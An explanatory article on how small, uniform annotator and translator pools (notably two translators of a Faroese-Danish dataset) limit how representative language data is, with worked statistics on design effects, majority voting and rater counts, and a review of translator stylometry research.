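# Small and demographically uniform annotator pools, and how well language data represents its speakers

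## Who writes and labels language data

A language dataset is a collection of text, often with labels or scores, that developers use to train or test language software. Some of the text comes from newspapers and websites. Dataset builders also ask people to write, translate, label or rate sentences. Anyone who does this work is an annotator, and all the people who worked on one dataset make up its annotator pool. Pools are often small, and their members are often similar in age, schooling or home region. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, have spent some years studying how much this matters.

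Faroese is a North Germanic language with roughly 70,000 speakers (Kunz, Debess and Simonsen, 2025, *Family Matters*). Between October 2019 and February 2020, two translators living in Denmark produced about 4,000 Faroese-Danish sentence pairs for the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU), as training material for machine translation. *The ITU Faroese Pairs Dataset* (Derczynski, Isfeldt and Djurhuus, 2022) describes both translators as highly educated women between 20 and 40, with Faroese as their first language and very good Danish. The paper is a data statement, a published account of who produced a dataset, from what sources and under what conditions.

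The source sentences came from the Faroese weekly newspaper Dimmalætting, the debates of the European Parliament, and Tatoeba, a volunteer-built collection of mostly informal example sentences. The newspaper supplied Faroese names and concepts, and the other two supplied formal and conversational language. The newspaper sentences were translated from Faroese into Danish, and the rest from Danish into Faroese. Journalists therefore wrote part of the Faroese in the dataset, but one of two translators wrote each Faroese sentence that came from the debates or Tatoeba.

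Derczynski and colleagues told the translators to favour fluency in the target language over fidelity to the source, which left them more room for their own phrasing. Each source sentence has only one translation, so users of the data cannot see how the other translator would have phrased it. Nobody checked the translations for quality. The paper lists as a limitation that the translations cover only two native speakers' style.

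Even the make-up of this tiny pool is uncertain. Derczynski describes the translators as one man and one woman, both in their twenties with master's degrees, in *ITU Faroese Danish parallel text*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. The paper gives a fuller account and is probably more reliable, but with only two translators, a single error determines whether the pool is recorded as all women or evenly split. The dataset's size has also changed. Derczynski (2020) promised 5,000 pairs in an earlier release, *NLPL Faroese/Danish Parallel Corpus*, and the current one has 3,995.

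There is little sign that these two people's Faroese shaped later translation systems. *A Human Perspective on GPT-4 Translations* (Simonsen and Einarsson, 2024) reviews the parallel data available for Faroese. It discusses the Sprotin corpus, which has over 100,000 sentences that people translated from English, and FLORES-200, a multilingual test set from Meta, but does not mention the ITU pairs. In *Rethinking Low-Resource MT*, Scalvini, Debess and colleagues (2025) trained their models on Sprotin, in some cases adding some 70,000 Faroese sentences with machine-made English versions. *Prompt Engineering Enhances Faroese MT, but Only Humans Can Tell* (Scalvini, Simonsen and colleagues, 2025) also used Sprotin and FLORES-200. All of this work pairs Faroese with English, which is the most likely reason it did not use the ITU set, which pairs Faroese with Danish and is one twenty-fifth the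 size of Sprotin. The Centre for Language Technology at the University of the Faroe Islands still lists what appears to be the ITU corpus in its catalogue.

This pool size is quite ordinary for Faroese, however. Simonsen and Einarsson had a single native speaker, one of the two authors, grade 850 machine translations. Scalvini, Debess and colleagues used two native-speaking linguists, who ranked the four systems in the same order but spread their scores differently. Two raters are too few to show which of them is the more typical Faroese reader. Kunz and colleagues also used two linguists, and they turned the errors marked by the earlier pair into 680 test items for new models, so their benchmark partly reflects two people's sense of what counts as a mistake.

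### Jobs, pools and targets

What annotators can contribute to the data depends on their job. Writers choose both the subject and the wording, while translators choose only the wording. Labellers assign categories such as "toxic" or "not toxic" to existing text. Raters judge a system's output, for instance by scoring a translation from 0 to 100 or by picking the better of two chatbot answers. Records of such picks are called preference data. Developers use them in post-training, the later stage in which a language model learns from example answers and from human ratings of its own answers. Writers also work at this stage, composing the example answers.

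Pool size is the number of different people in the pool, regardless of how many items they made. Two translators who produce four thousand sentence pairs are still a pool of two. Concentration is the share of a dataset that its most productive annotators made. Derczynski and colleagues do not report how the two translators divided the work, but one of them must have done at least half. Concentration is hard to infer from the size of a larger pool, since a hundred translators could contribute one percent each, or one of them could contribute ninety percent.

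An annotator pool can be uniform in some traits and varied in others. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people per language label Reddit comments for toxicity in six languages. The three who labelled the Turkish comments were all men aged 18 to 24, from Turkey, studying for a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence. The three who labelled the Arabic comments were more varied in sex and region (two women and a man, from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan), but almost as uniform in age and field of study, since all were in the same age bracket and studying AI or computer science.

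The labels can't show whether similar annotators agree more often, because each group had only three annotators and read different comments. The Turkish group agreed most about what was toxic, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the Arabic group scored 0.42. The Dutch group scored only 0.32, although its members were all from the Netherlands and all left-leaning or liberal.

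Coverage is the range of dialects, registers, words and subjects in a dataset's text. Builders can widen it without recruiting more people, as Derczynski and colleagues did by mixing news, debates and chat. However, the informal Faroese in their data reflects how two educated bilinguals in Denmark would write it.

Representativeness describes how closely a pool, or the text it produces, matches a target population, so the term has no meaning until someone names the target. Two translators in Copenhagen are a poor match for everybody who speaks Faroese, but they may be adequate if the target is the users of a tool that turns Danish official prose into readable Faroese. For comments that insult a group, the target might be the platform's users or the people the comments are about, and those two choices could call for entirely different labellers.

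Denton, Díaz and colleagues argue in *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) that there is no single correct way to assemble an annotator pool. They advise builders to start from the intended use and the communities that a model is most likely to affect. They also acknowledge that for some tasks, such as applying a platform's written rules, a builder would want annotators to set their own experience aside. The labels should then match the rules, and a demographically balanced pool would not help if its members misread the rules.

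### Why pools end up small and alike

Limited budgets are an obvious reason for small annotator pools. Derczynski and colleagues wanted "as much impact as possible, given budget constraints", and a single university department paid for everything. Each additional annotator also has to be prepared before producing usable labels. Schouten and colleagues put their student labellers through two practice batches of five threads each, with a feedback meeting after each batch. The two raters in the study by Kunz and colleagues examined sample outputs together, rewrote the scoring guidelines until they agreed, tried about ten items separately, met again to resolve their differences and kept checking in afterwards. Dividing the same work among ten people instead of two would multiply much of that preparation by five without producing more labels.

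This kind of preparation also makes raters judge more alike, as intended, so two raters who have argued over every edge case until they agreed are no longer fully independent.

Dataset builders also screen annotators for quality. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of machine translations with invented or missing content, used two professional translators per language and admitted them only after a qualification test. This seems reasonable, since the task requires a close reading of both languages. Denton and colleagues object more broadly that those who commission crowd work often choose workers on quality metrics and give little attention to their backgrounds, while the platforms treat workers as interchangeable. Builders who screen only for accuracy do not find out which people the screening excluded.

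For many languages, the translators a project can reach are not the most fluent speakers. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, attributes this to migration. As an economy moves away from farming and other primary production, young people leave the countryside for cities and universities. Older people remain fully proficient in the local language and usually speak the country's official language too, while younger people speak the official language and often English but are less proficient in the local one. Projects that require English therefore tend to recruit translators who know the local language less well. *Omnilingual MT* recommends pairing such languages with whichever major language their speakers know best, such as Spanish for K'iche' in Guatemala.

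By that standard, Danish was a sensible language to pair with Faroese. But Derczynski and colleagues explained the task in English, so their translators needed professional-level English as well as Danish and Faroese. Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but it also makes the people who qualify more likely to have been to university.

Researchers also recruit people who are nearby and have time, and these are mostly academics and students. Derczynski and colleagues looked only for native speakers in Copenhagen who were "available for casual translation work", although most speakers of Faroese live in the Faroe Islands. Schouten and colleagues, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, recruited students for four of their languages and academic staff and doctoral candidates for the other two.

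In 2025, the university announced an English–Faroese translation platform on which any speaker could correct the output, with the corrections used to improve the model (Centre for Language Technology, *Research Council Funds Machine Translation*, 2025). An open invitation can greatly enlarge the pool, but it does less to reduce concentration or homogeneity if a few enthusiasts submit most of the corrections. The announcement predates any count of who took part.

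### Who does the work now

Evidence about today's annotators is fragmentary, and the best of it concerns research datasets, whose builders sometimes publish who took part. For ToxiREX, a 2026 dataset, 17 people labelled just under 3,000 comments, with one person working on both Dutch and English. Twelve were students, 10 of them taking bachelor's degrees in AI or computer science. None of the three who labelled the English comments gave English as a native language; theirs were Dutch, Persian and Russian. Fluent second-language readers may label English perfectly well, but a user who assumed that native speakers had done it would be wrong. Schouten and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the much larger training set of 125,000 comments, so the human labels served only for evaluation.

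AI companies, by contrast, get much of their labelling and rating done through chains of contractors, and more is known about these workers' conditions than about who they are. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The survey is small and both organisations campaign on working conditions, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. It still gives reason to doubt that this workforce resembles the university pools. Low pay and unpredictable hours will attract some people and shut out others, so the workers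 won't be a random sample of the public.

Working conditions also affect how much of an annotator's own view reaches the data. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those working to a time estimate felt it was often too short for accurate work. Denton and colleagues report that workers also tend to assume that whoever commissioned the task knows best, and try to guess the answer that person wants when an item is ambiguous. If this is common, a pool of very different people can still produce similar labels.

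## What a small or uniform pool can miss, in numbers

A dataset with thousands of sentences can hold very little information about how people write if only a few people wrote them. Suppose a team scores each sentence for formality, from 0 to 100, and uses the average to estimate how formally speakers of the language write. Statisticians usually judge such an estimate by its expected squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, averaged over all the datasets the team's recruiting method could have produced.

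### Three sources of error

If everyone contributes the same number of sentences, each sentence comes from one person, and the team picks people independently of one another, the error has three parts:

expected squared error = b² + B/n + W/N

Here b is the selection bias, the gap between the average of the group the team recruits from and the average of the target population. B is the between-person variance, which measures how much members of that group differ in their usual formality, and n is the number of people in the pool. W is the leftover variance, which measures how much one person's sentences differ from each other, and N is the total number of sentences.

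Each score is the sum of the group's average, the writer's usual distance from that average, and whatever is peculiar to the sentence. When the scores are averaged, the sentences' peculiarities can cancel out over N sentences, but the writers' differences can cancel out over only n writers. The group's average is part of every score, so averaging doesn't remove it.

In an invented example, the team recruits from a group that writes two points more formally than speakers at large, with B = 5 and W = 95. Two people who write 4,000 sentences give an error of 4 + 2.5 + 0.02, or about 6.5. Doubling the sentences to 8,000 removes only about 0.01. Forty people from the same group reduce the middle term to 0.125, but the total would stay above 4 even with four thousand people. Ten people picked at random from all speakers give a total of about 0.5, or about 1.5 if B is three times as large among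 all speakers as it is in the group.

The team can't work out b from the dataset alone. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows this with two imaginary populations. In the first, scores are spread evenly and everyone gets into the sample. In the second, high scores are more common, but high scorers are less likely to get in, by just enough to make the two samples look identical. Yet a cutoff with 90% of the first population below it has only about 82% of the second below it. The size of that gap depends on how strong a selection Noonan assumed, but the team couldn't tell the two populations apart with any amount of extra data from the same source.

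High agreement among annotators isn't much reassurance either. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of agreement among people who mark objects in images, simulated raters who followed different conventions. Agreement fell when the raters were split into two camps of similar size and rose when they shared a convention. A pool of similar people will tend to have a small B and therefore look consistent, whatever the value of b. Choosing people by age or region may not help. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), which proposes a way to reweight labels, notes that weighting reduces bias only when the traits it uses correlate with the labels. The same is presumably true of recruitment.

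Like representativeness, these errors depend on whom the data is meant to describe. A team that only wants to describe its own two writers has no selection bias or between-person error.

### What 4,000 sentences are worth

Survey researchers met the same problem long ago, because interviewing ten households on one street is cheaper than interviewing ten across a country, and neighbours tend to be alike. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish proposed the design effect, the factor by which this kind of clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to several texts by one person. With m items from each person, the design effect is approximately

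1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between items by the same person. It equals B/(B + W), the share of the total variance that lies between people. In the formality example that is 5/100, or 0.05, a value chosen purely for illustration.

The formula comes from rearranging the last two terms of the error. The total variance is V = B + W. Since N = nm, B/n equals mρV/N, and W/N equals (1 − ρ)V/N. Their sum is [1 + (m − 1)ρ]V/N, where V/N is the error that N independent sentences would have.

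If two people write 2,000 sentences each, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.05, or about 101. The effective sample size is 4,000 / 101, or about 40, so the 4,000 sentences carry roughly as much information about average formality as 40 sentences by 40 different people. If 40 people write 100 sentences each, the design effect is 5.95 and the effective sample size is about 670. The table gives the effective size of 4,000 sentences for other pools and correlations.

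| Correlation ρ | 2 people | 10 people | 40 people | 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 190 | 800 | 2,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 190 | 670 | 2,800 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 50 | 190 | 1,400 |

The effective size of a sample written by n people cannot exceed n/ρ, however much they write. For two people and a ρ of 0.05, the limit is 40. Two people who write 4,000 sentences between them already reach 39.6, so a million more sentences would add almost nothing. If three people write the 4,000 sentences instead, the effective size rises to 59.

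ρ depends on what the team is measuring. If two translators each always spell a word their own way, ρ for that spelling is 1, and a thousand examples from one of them add no information beyond the first. The length of a translated sentence depends mostly on the source, so ρ for length is probably small. Noonan measured the same effect in news text, with sentences grouped by document rather than by person. Samples of about 1,000 sentences, taken as whole documents, gave as much information as 217 independent sentences for estimating the median of a model's scores, and as much as 621 for the 95th percentile. A dataset therefore has no single effective size, and the 40 above applies only to formality.

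The error also depends on how unevenly people contribute. When contributions are unequal, Anglin follows Kish in using the average number of items per person for m, as a reasonable approximation. Noonan instead uses a weighted average, the sum of the squared contributions divided by the total number of items, and warns that the plain average understates the error when ρ is positive. If one person in the earlier example of 40 people and 4,000 sentences writes half the sentences and the other 39 share the rest equally, the plain average is still 100 sentences per person, which gives an effective sample size of 670. The weighted average is about 1,026, which gives 77, roughly what four people would provide if they divided the work evenly. Noonan's version is safer for datasets with a few very productive annotators.

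Very small pools have a further problem, because a team with two writers provides only one difference between people from which to estimate how much people differ. Anglin therefore recommends multiplying the effective size by (1.96/t)² when calculating a 95% confidence interval, where t is a multiplier that grows as the number of people falls. For 40 people, t is 2.02, and an effective size of 670 becomes about 630. For two people, the number of translators in the Faroese dataset, t is 12.7, and an effective size of 40 becomes about 1, which leaves almost no precision. The correction matters little with 20 people. In Anglin's simulations with that many people and around 30 texts each, one common type of interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time without the correction and 94.7% with it.

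### Variants that nobody in the pool uses

A dataset can also lack a word or construction altogether. Suppose 30% of a language's speakers use a variant and the rest never do. The probability that neither of two randomly chosen speakers uses it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. For ten speakers, the probability that none uses it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%.

Suppose instead that all ten come from a group in which only 5% use the variant, say graduates in the capital. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so these ten are more likely to miss the variant than two random speakers are. The team would need about 70 people from this group to reduce the risk to 3%, the same as with ten random speakers. If nobody in the group uses the variant, adding more people from it won't reduce the risk at all.

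A dataset can include a variant and still misrepresent how common it is. If 30% of speakers use the variant, a sample of two random speakers will give an estimate of 0% (49% of the time), 50% (42%) or 100% (9%). A sample of ten will include two, three or four users about 70% of the time, which gives a roughly correct estimate.

These figures assume that each person either uses the variant or does not, and that those who use it will do so at least once in their share of the text. Real speakers often switch between variants. At the opposite extreme, if every speaker chose the variant on 30% of occasions, two people with ten occasions each would miss it less than 0.1% of the time, and collecting more sentences from each person would make up for having few people. Most variation probably lies between these extremes, with regional vocabulary likely closer to the first and choices that depend on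 mood or context closer to the second.

### Majority votes

Even a perfectly representative pool can yield unrepresentative labels, because dataset builders often merge several people's labels by majority vote. Suppose 20% of a population reads a type of joke as an insult, and a fresh set of five random annotators votes on each joke. The minority reading becomes the label only if at least three of the five hold it. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the probability that exactly three hold it is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. The probability of four or five adds another 0.7%, so about 6% of these jokes would be labeled insults.

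So "insult" becomes the label on 6% of these jokes, although a fifth of the population would have chosen it for every one. At least one of the five annotators chooses "insult" on 67% of the jokes, so the builders usually collect the minority reading and then discard it. Larger panels make this worse, and with eleven annotators the minority reading wins about 1% of the time. With one random annotator per joke, it would appear on 20% of jokes, which matches its share of the population, but nobody could tell from the labels which jokes divide opinion.

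If the same five people label the whole dataset and never change their minds, there is a 94% chance that "insult" appears on none of these jokes and a 6% chance that it appears on all of them.

Majority voting works well when the 20% are mistakes. By the same arithmetic, the majority label from five annotators who are each right 80% of the time and err independently is correct 94% of the time. Majority voting is a problem for tasks that have no single right answer, where annotators often disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement scores of 0.27 out of 1 for the emotion dataset GoEmotions and 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. If a minority reading comes mainly from one social group, the vote can remove most of that group's view, a danger that *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) also raises.

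### More items or more raters per item

A team with a fixed budget can buy one rating for each of many items or many ratings for each of a few items. Researchers have mostly studied this choice for test sets, where the aim is to tell a better model from a slightly worse one.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used statistical models fitted to real datasets to simulate human raters and two artificial systems. One system's answers had the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's had a distorted version of it. For many common metrics, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough for a standard significance test to separate the two systems. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item when the metric was the gap between average human and average system ratings. A metric that only counted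 which system came closer on each item gained more from extra items.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for categorical labels, such as toxic or not toxic. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, usually with more than 10 raters per item. For accuracy against the majority vote, one rater per item was often best. On a set of social media comments, accuracy took 2,500 ratings, one per comment. A metric that compares the full spread of human answers with that of model answers took only 1,000 ratings on the same data, with 120 raters per comment.

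That second design is hard to recommend as it stands, because 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments. In another case, the best design used 250 ratings with 240 raters per item, which is enough for only one tweet. The simulation draws every item from one distribution, so it doesn't measure the benefit of covering more subjects or dialects. Its results are therefore weaker evidence that a few items are enough than that each item needs more than a handful of raters.

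In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) advise adding items when the goal is to match the majority vote and adding raters per item when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. They say that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often take more than 10. They compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant by asking 1,000 people to try one meal each or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The second approach gets more opinions on each meal, but from a pool of 20 people instead of 1,000. An annotation team can easily make the same trade, adding raters per item while reducing the number of people in its pool.

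Both sets of simulations treated ratings of different items as unrelated, as if each rater saw only one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the set of social media comments, the same people had rated batches of 20, and accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several metrics, including accuracy. For the metric based on average differences, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on those comments and from 40 to 100 on a set of 350 chatbot conversations. When the two systems being compared were more alike, the accuracy comparison on the chatbot data took 25,000 ratings if the analysis ignored raters' identities, but even 50,000 were too few if it tracked them. This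 design effect in real ratings suggests that the earlier recommendations were too low.

Preference data has the same limit. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that detecting a real preference 90% of the time takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance from an even split. If people prefer one chatbot's answers 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and about 730 judgments are needed. Lee calls such figures best cases because they assume independent judgments. With ρ at 0.05, a pool of fewer than 37 people cannot reach an effective size of 730, no matter how many answers each person compares.

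Some evidence suggests that a small pool can be enough for some purposes. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, tested how well they could predict one annotator's emotion label for a line of dialogue from other annotators' labels for the same line. On one dataset, the first additional label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 units and the second by only 0.221, and two other datasets showed a similar drop. In *KαLOS finds Consensus*, the gains in agreement flattened out after about six to eight raters. For a team that wants a decent guess at the typical answer, a few raters per item may be enough, and the rest of the money is better spent on new items. But Wen and colleagues' test used datasets with only three annotators per line, so it couldn't measure what a tenth would add, and a team that wants to know how opinion divides needs more than the typical answer.

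None of these rater counts corrects for selection bias. Homan and colleagues state that their method estimates sampling error and does not account for unrepresentative samples, so a team could follow their advice with 25 computer science students per item and leave b unchanged. Getting raters from every relevant group for every item is expensive. An item needs 59 randomly chosen raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 5% of the population. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators' labels vary, gives cost as the likely reason datasets fall short of this, and raises the concern that requiring many annotations per item could shut out research teams with little funding.

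## How a translator's own style enters the text

Two careful translators will rarely translate a sentence the same way. Each chooses between near-synonyms and decides which clause comes first, how formal to be, and how much to spell out what the source leaves implicit. The source limits these choices but usually leaves more than one option.

In an invented example, Anna and Jonas each translate two short German sentences: "Der Laden war schon zu. Er konnte das Brot erst am nächsten Tag kaufen." Anna writes, "The shop was already shut. He couldn't buy the bread till the next day." Jonas writes, "Because the store had already closed, he was unable to buy the bread until the following day." Both translations are correct. Anna uses "shop" and "till" where Jonas uses "store" and "until", and her "couldn't" is less formal than his "was unable to". Jonas also merges the two sentences, puts the reason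 first though it could also go last, and adds a "because" that the German only implies.

A preference too weak to notice in any one sentence can identify a translator over the length of a book. Suppose Anna chooses "till" over "until" 60% of the time and Jonas 40%, and an unsigned translation is equally likely to be by either of them. A single "till" makes the odds 3 to 2 in favour of Anna. Sixty instances of "till" and forty of "until" make them about 3,300 to 1, if each choice is independent of the others.

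### Style as habit

In *Towards a Methodology for Investigating the Style of a Literary Translator*, the translation scholar Mona Baker (2000) asked whether literary translators have distinctive styles of their own. According to Baker, researchers had paid this question little attention because they associated style with original writing. Baker likened a translator's style to a thumb-print. In this view, style includes the choice of what to translate and the use of prefaces and footnotes, but it consists mainly of recurring linguistic habits, conscious or not, rather than one-off interventions.

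One of Baker's examples was how often two translators used the verbs "say" and "tell". The frequencies differed, but one translator worked from Portuguese and Spanish and the other from Arabic, on different books. El-Fiqi, Petraki and Abbass (2019) point out in *Network motifs for translator stylometry identification* that the source languages or the books could explain the difference.

A translator's style is easier to isolate when two people translate the same book. Marion Winters compared two German translations of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Beautiful and Damned*, both from 1998. Where Fitzgerald repeats a verb of speaking, Hans-Christian Oeser tended to repeat it too, while Renate Orth-Guttmann varied it and told Winters that German readers dislike seeing "sagte" ("said") repeated. Wallaert, in *The Elephant in the Dark*, objects that Winters chose a feature to count without first reading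 the texts closely, and that a translator's style may lie in the unique choices that counting misses. This objection is serious if the aim is to understand a novel, but it matters less for a dataset, where the concern is what thousands of sentences have in common.

### Identifying a translator by counting words

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, measures these habits. A researcher calculates how often texts by known translators use the most common words, such as "the", "of" and "not", and sometimes the most common word pairs. The researcher then trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories, to tell the translators apart by the combination of these frequencies, and tests it on texts it has not seen. Common words work well for this because writers choose them largely without thinking and need them whatever the topic.

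Burrows's Delta, an older and simpler method, measures the distance between two texts. For each of k common words, the researcher takes the word's frequency in a text, subtracts its average frequency in the whole collection and divides by its standard deviation. The result, z, gives rarer words as much say as "the". Delta is the average gap between the two texts' values:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ |z₁ − z₂|

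An unsigned text goes to the candidate with the smallest Delta.

Classifiers can be good at identifying translators by their style. Lynch and Vogel (2018), in *The translator's visibility*, used common words and word pairs to tell apart two English translators of Henrik Ibsen's plays and two of Anton Chekhov's prose. Accuracy averaged over 90%, and the translators' styles remained recognisable across different works by the same author. El-Fiqi and colleagues tested English translations of the Qur'an, which they considered a harder case because a sacred text leaves translators little freedom. They also tested three translations of *Don Quixote*. Traditional measures of vocabulary richness did not identify the translators. The team then represented each text as a network, with words linked to the words that follow them, and counted small recurring patterns of links. With three translators to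 choose from, the classifier was right 83% of the time on average, against 33% for guessing.

Both studies used long stretches of text. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2025) used single paragraphs from seven novels, each in two human translations and one machine translation. Its classifiers identified which of the three versions a paragraph came from with 86% accuracy on average, ranging from 77% for a Japanese novel to 99% for a Chinese one. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the machine translations, but even if the classifiers recognised all of them, they must have named the right translator for at least 79% of the human paragraphs, compared with 50% by chance. For the Japanese novel, the same calculation gives only about 65%. The Chinese novel, *Dream of the Red Chamber*, was probably easy because one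 of its translators wrote ornately, in the manner of "he prosecuted a further perusal of what came next".

### When the original author shows through

Other studies have found the translator's style hard to detect. In 2012, Jan Rybicki applied Delta to large collections of translated novels. The novels grouped by original author, and the translators could barely be detected. Mikhailov and Villikka had reported something similar in 2001 for Russian fiction translated into Finnish, where different people's translations of one text resembled each other more than one person's translations of different texts.

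An author's style can survive translation even though the translator replaces nearly every word, because the author still decides how much dialogue there is, how long the sentences run and how often characters think, sigh or reply. These choices affect how often common words appear. Lynch (2014), in *A Supervised Learning Approach Towards Profiling the Preservation of Authorial Style*, tested a complaint by the poet Joseph Brodsky and others that Constance Garnett, the prolific English translator of Russian novels, made every author sound like Garnett. A classifier sorted 942 passages of Garnett's English into Turgenev, Dostoevsky and Chekhov with up to 95% accuracy. Passages from the same book could probably appear in both the training and test data, which would make the task easier, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the complaint that Garnett's authors all sound the same.

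Hoover (2019), in *The Invisible Translator Revisited*, showed that an author's style and a translator's style can both be detected in the same texts. Hoover trained two classifiers on English translations of five Russian authors and tested them on translations of the same authors by different translators. They identified the right author 86% and 88% of the time. Hoover then trained them on Garnett's Tolstoy and on Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky's Dostoevsky, and tested them on the same translators' versions of other authors, so that they could not match texts by author. They identified the right translator 81% and 94% of the time, while always answering "Garnett" would have scored 61%. These figures are less precise than they look, because the test covered only 33 texts, each counted under 20 settings.

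Both lists of favourite words are very ordinary. Garnett wrote "till", "upon" and "scarcely", while Pevear and Volokhonsky wrote "until", "immediately" and contractions such as "didn't" and "I'll". Garnett died in 1946 and the other two are recent translators, so some of these differences may reflect the English of their time. Pagano, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship attribution in translated texts*, found signs of such a period effect among six Brazilian translators of English fiction, three active between 1930 and 1955 and three between 1990 and 2015. Translators from the same period tended to look alike, as did translations of the same novel. Using Delta, they matched two of the six test texts to the right translator, compared with about one expected from guessing.

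A translator's style is easiest to see when different translators work on the same author. In 2013 Rybicki and Magdalena Heydel studied a Polish translation of Virginia Woolf's *Night and Day* that Heydel had finished after the first translator died. Their method could detect the point where Heydel took over.

### Short sentences from many sources

Lynch's passages of Garnett were ten kilobytes each, or roughly 1,700 words, whereas a machine translation dataset may consist of unconnected sentences of about 20 words by many authors. If a translator has a favourite word that turns up once in 1,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about a 2% chance of containing it, but 2,000 such sentences will contain it about 40 times, and a model trained on the whole set is exposed to all of them. So a dataset can carry a strong imprint of its translators even if nobody could tell who translated any given line.

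Mixing sources probably makes the translator's style more noticeable, because no single author's style runs through the whole collection. It also makes the translator's style harder to measure. If one person translated all the parliamentary debates and another translated all the chat, a classifier that only separated the topics would appear to tell the translators apart. In a fair test, each translator would have worked on every kind of text.

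The language pair may matter too. Wijers (2023), in *Tracing the invisible translator*, examined 42 Dutch translations of Swedish books, produced by 14 translators. A search for each translator's distinctive vocabulary found some individual word choices but remarkably few function words, such as articles and prepositions. Wijers concluded that combining several measures can reveal a translator's style. Wijers had expected this style to be especially hard to detect in translations between closely related languages, though the study included no distant pair for comparison. If that expectation is right, the Faroese-Danish sentence pairs would show less of their two translators' styles than English-Faroese pairs would.

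Older results on how much text a classifier needs may also be out of date. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether current language models could name the author of a single story, paper, review or Reddit comment. Only 0.3% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. The test used original texts, not translations, but even a short text may reveal who produced it.

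### What all translations share

Translated sentences can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the translator. In 1986 the Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term translationese for the regular features that set translated text apart from text first written in the same language. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives a simple example. A Swede would say "Jag är översättare", literally "I am translator", but a translation from English may keep the English article and read "Jag är en översättare".

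*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) recounts Baker's 1993 argument that translations also share traits whatever their source language. They tend to be simpler in words and grammar than original writing, more explicit and more conventional. Jonas's added "because" would be an example of greater explicitness. In *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, Kunilovskaya (2026) describes translationese as largely independent of quality, and suggests that a text with none of it might be closer to an adaptation than a translation. Kunilovskaya used English and German debates from the European Parliament to test whether translators fall back on translationese when a passage is hard, and found that difficulty explained only part of it.

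People, including translation experts, are poor at telling translated from original text, but classifiers do better when they have enough text. In earlier work that Kunilovskaya describes, a classifier using grammatical features correctly identified 80% of English and 89% of German speeches of about 700 words. Signs of translation are much weaker in a single sentence, and so are signs of personal style.

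The source language also affects how a translation reads. In 2008 Hans van Halteren identified the source language of European Parliament speeches with over 90% accuracy. The phrase "a certain number" was more common in English translations of French speeches, and "framework conditions" in those of German speeches. Koppel and Ordan (2011) found that a classifier trained to spot translations from one language did worse on translations from another, and described translationese as having "dialects".

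Translated sentences can therefore be uniform because they are translations, because they come from one source language, or because only a few people translated them. Hiring more translators reduces only the last of these effects. In a study of how people write when they are not translating, the other two act like the selection bias in the earlier formality example, and adding translators does not remove them.

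Translating from several source languages would weaken the influence of any one of them on the text. To avoid the effects of translation altogether, dataset builders need text that speakers compose themselves, for instance by describing a series of pictures. Ignoring these effects may harm models, since *Dialects of Translationese* cites evidence that models trained on translated instructions develop weaker preferences for idiomatic language.

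Adding translators to a pool dilutes personal style only to the extent that the translators differ. In *Towards a more comprehensive theoretical framework for translator style*, Sun argues that translators share some elements of their style with others, and that a translator's style can change over a career. Ten graduates of the same course may share habits that an eleventh graduate would also have.

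### Three translators per language

In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) tested how much machine translation helps professionals working from English into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. They hired three translators per language, 18 in all, to keep one person's preferences from distorting the results. In the main phase, each document was a fragment of three to five sentences, and the translators produced three versions of it in each language: one from scratch, one by editing Google Translate's output and one by editing another system's output. The order of tasks differed between translators so that a fast or wordy translator wouldn't always use the same method.

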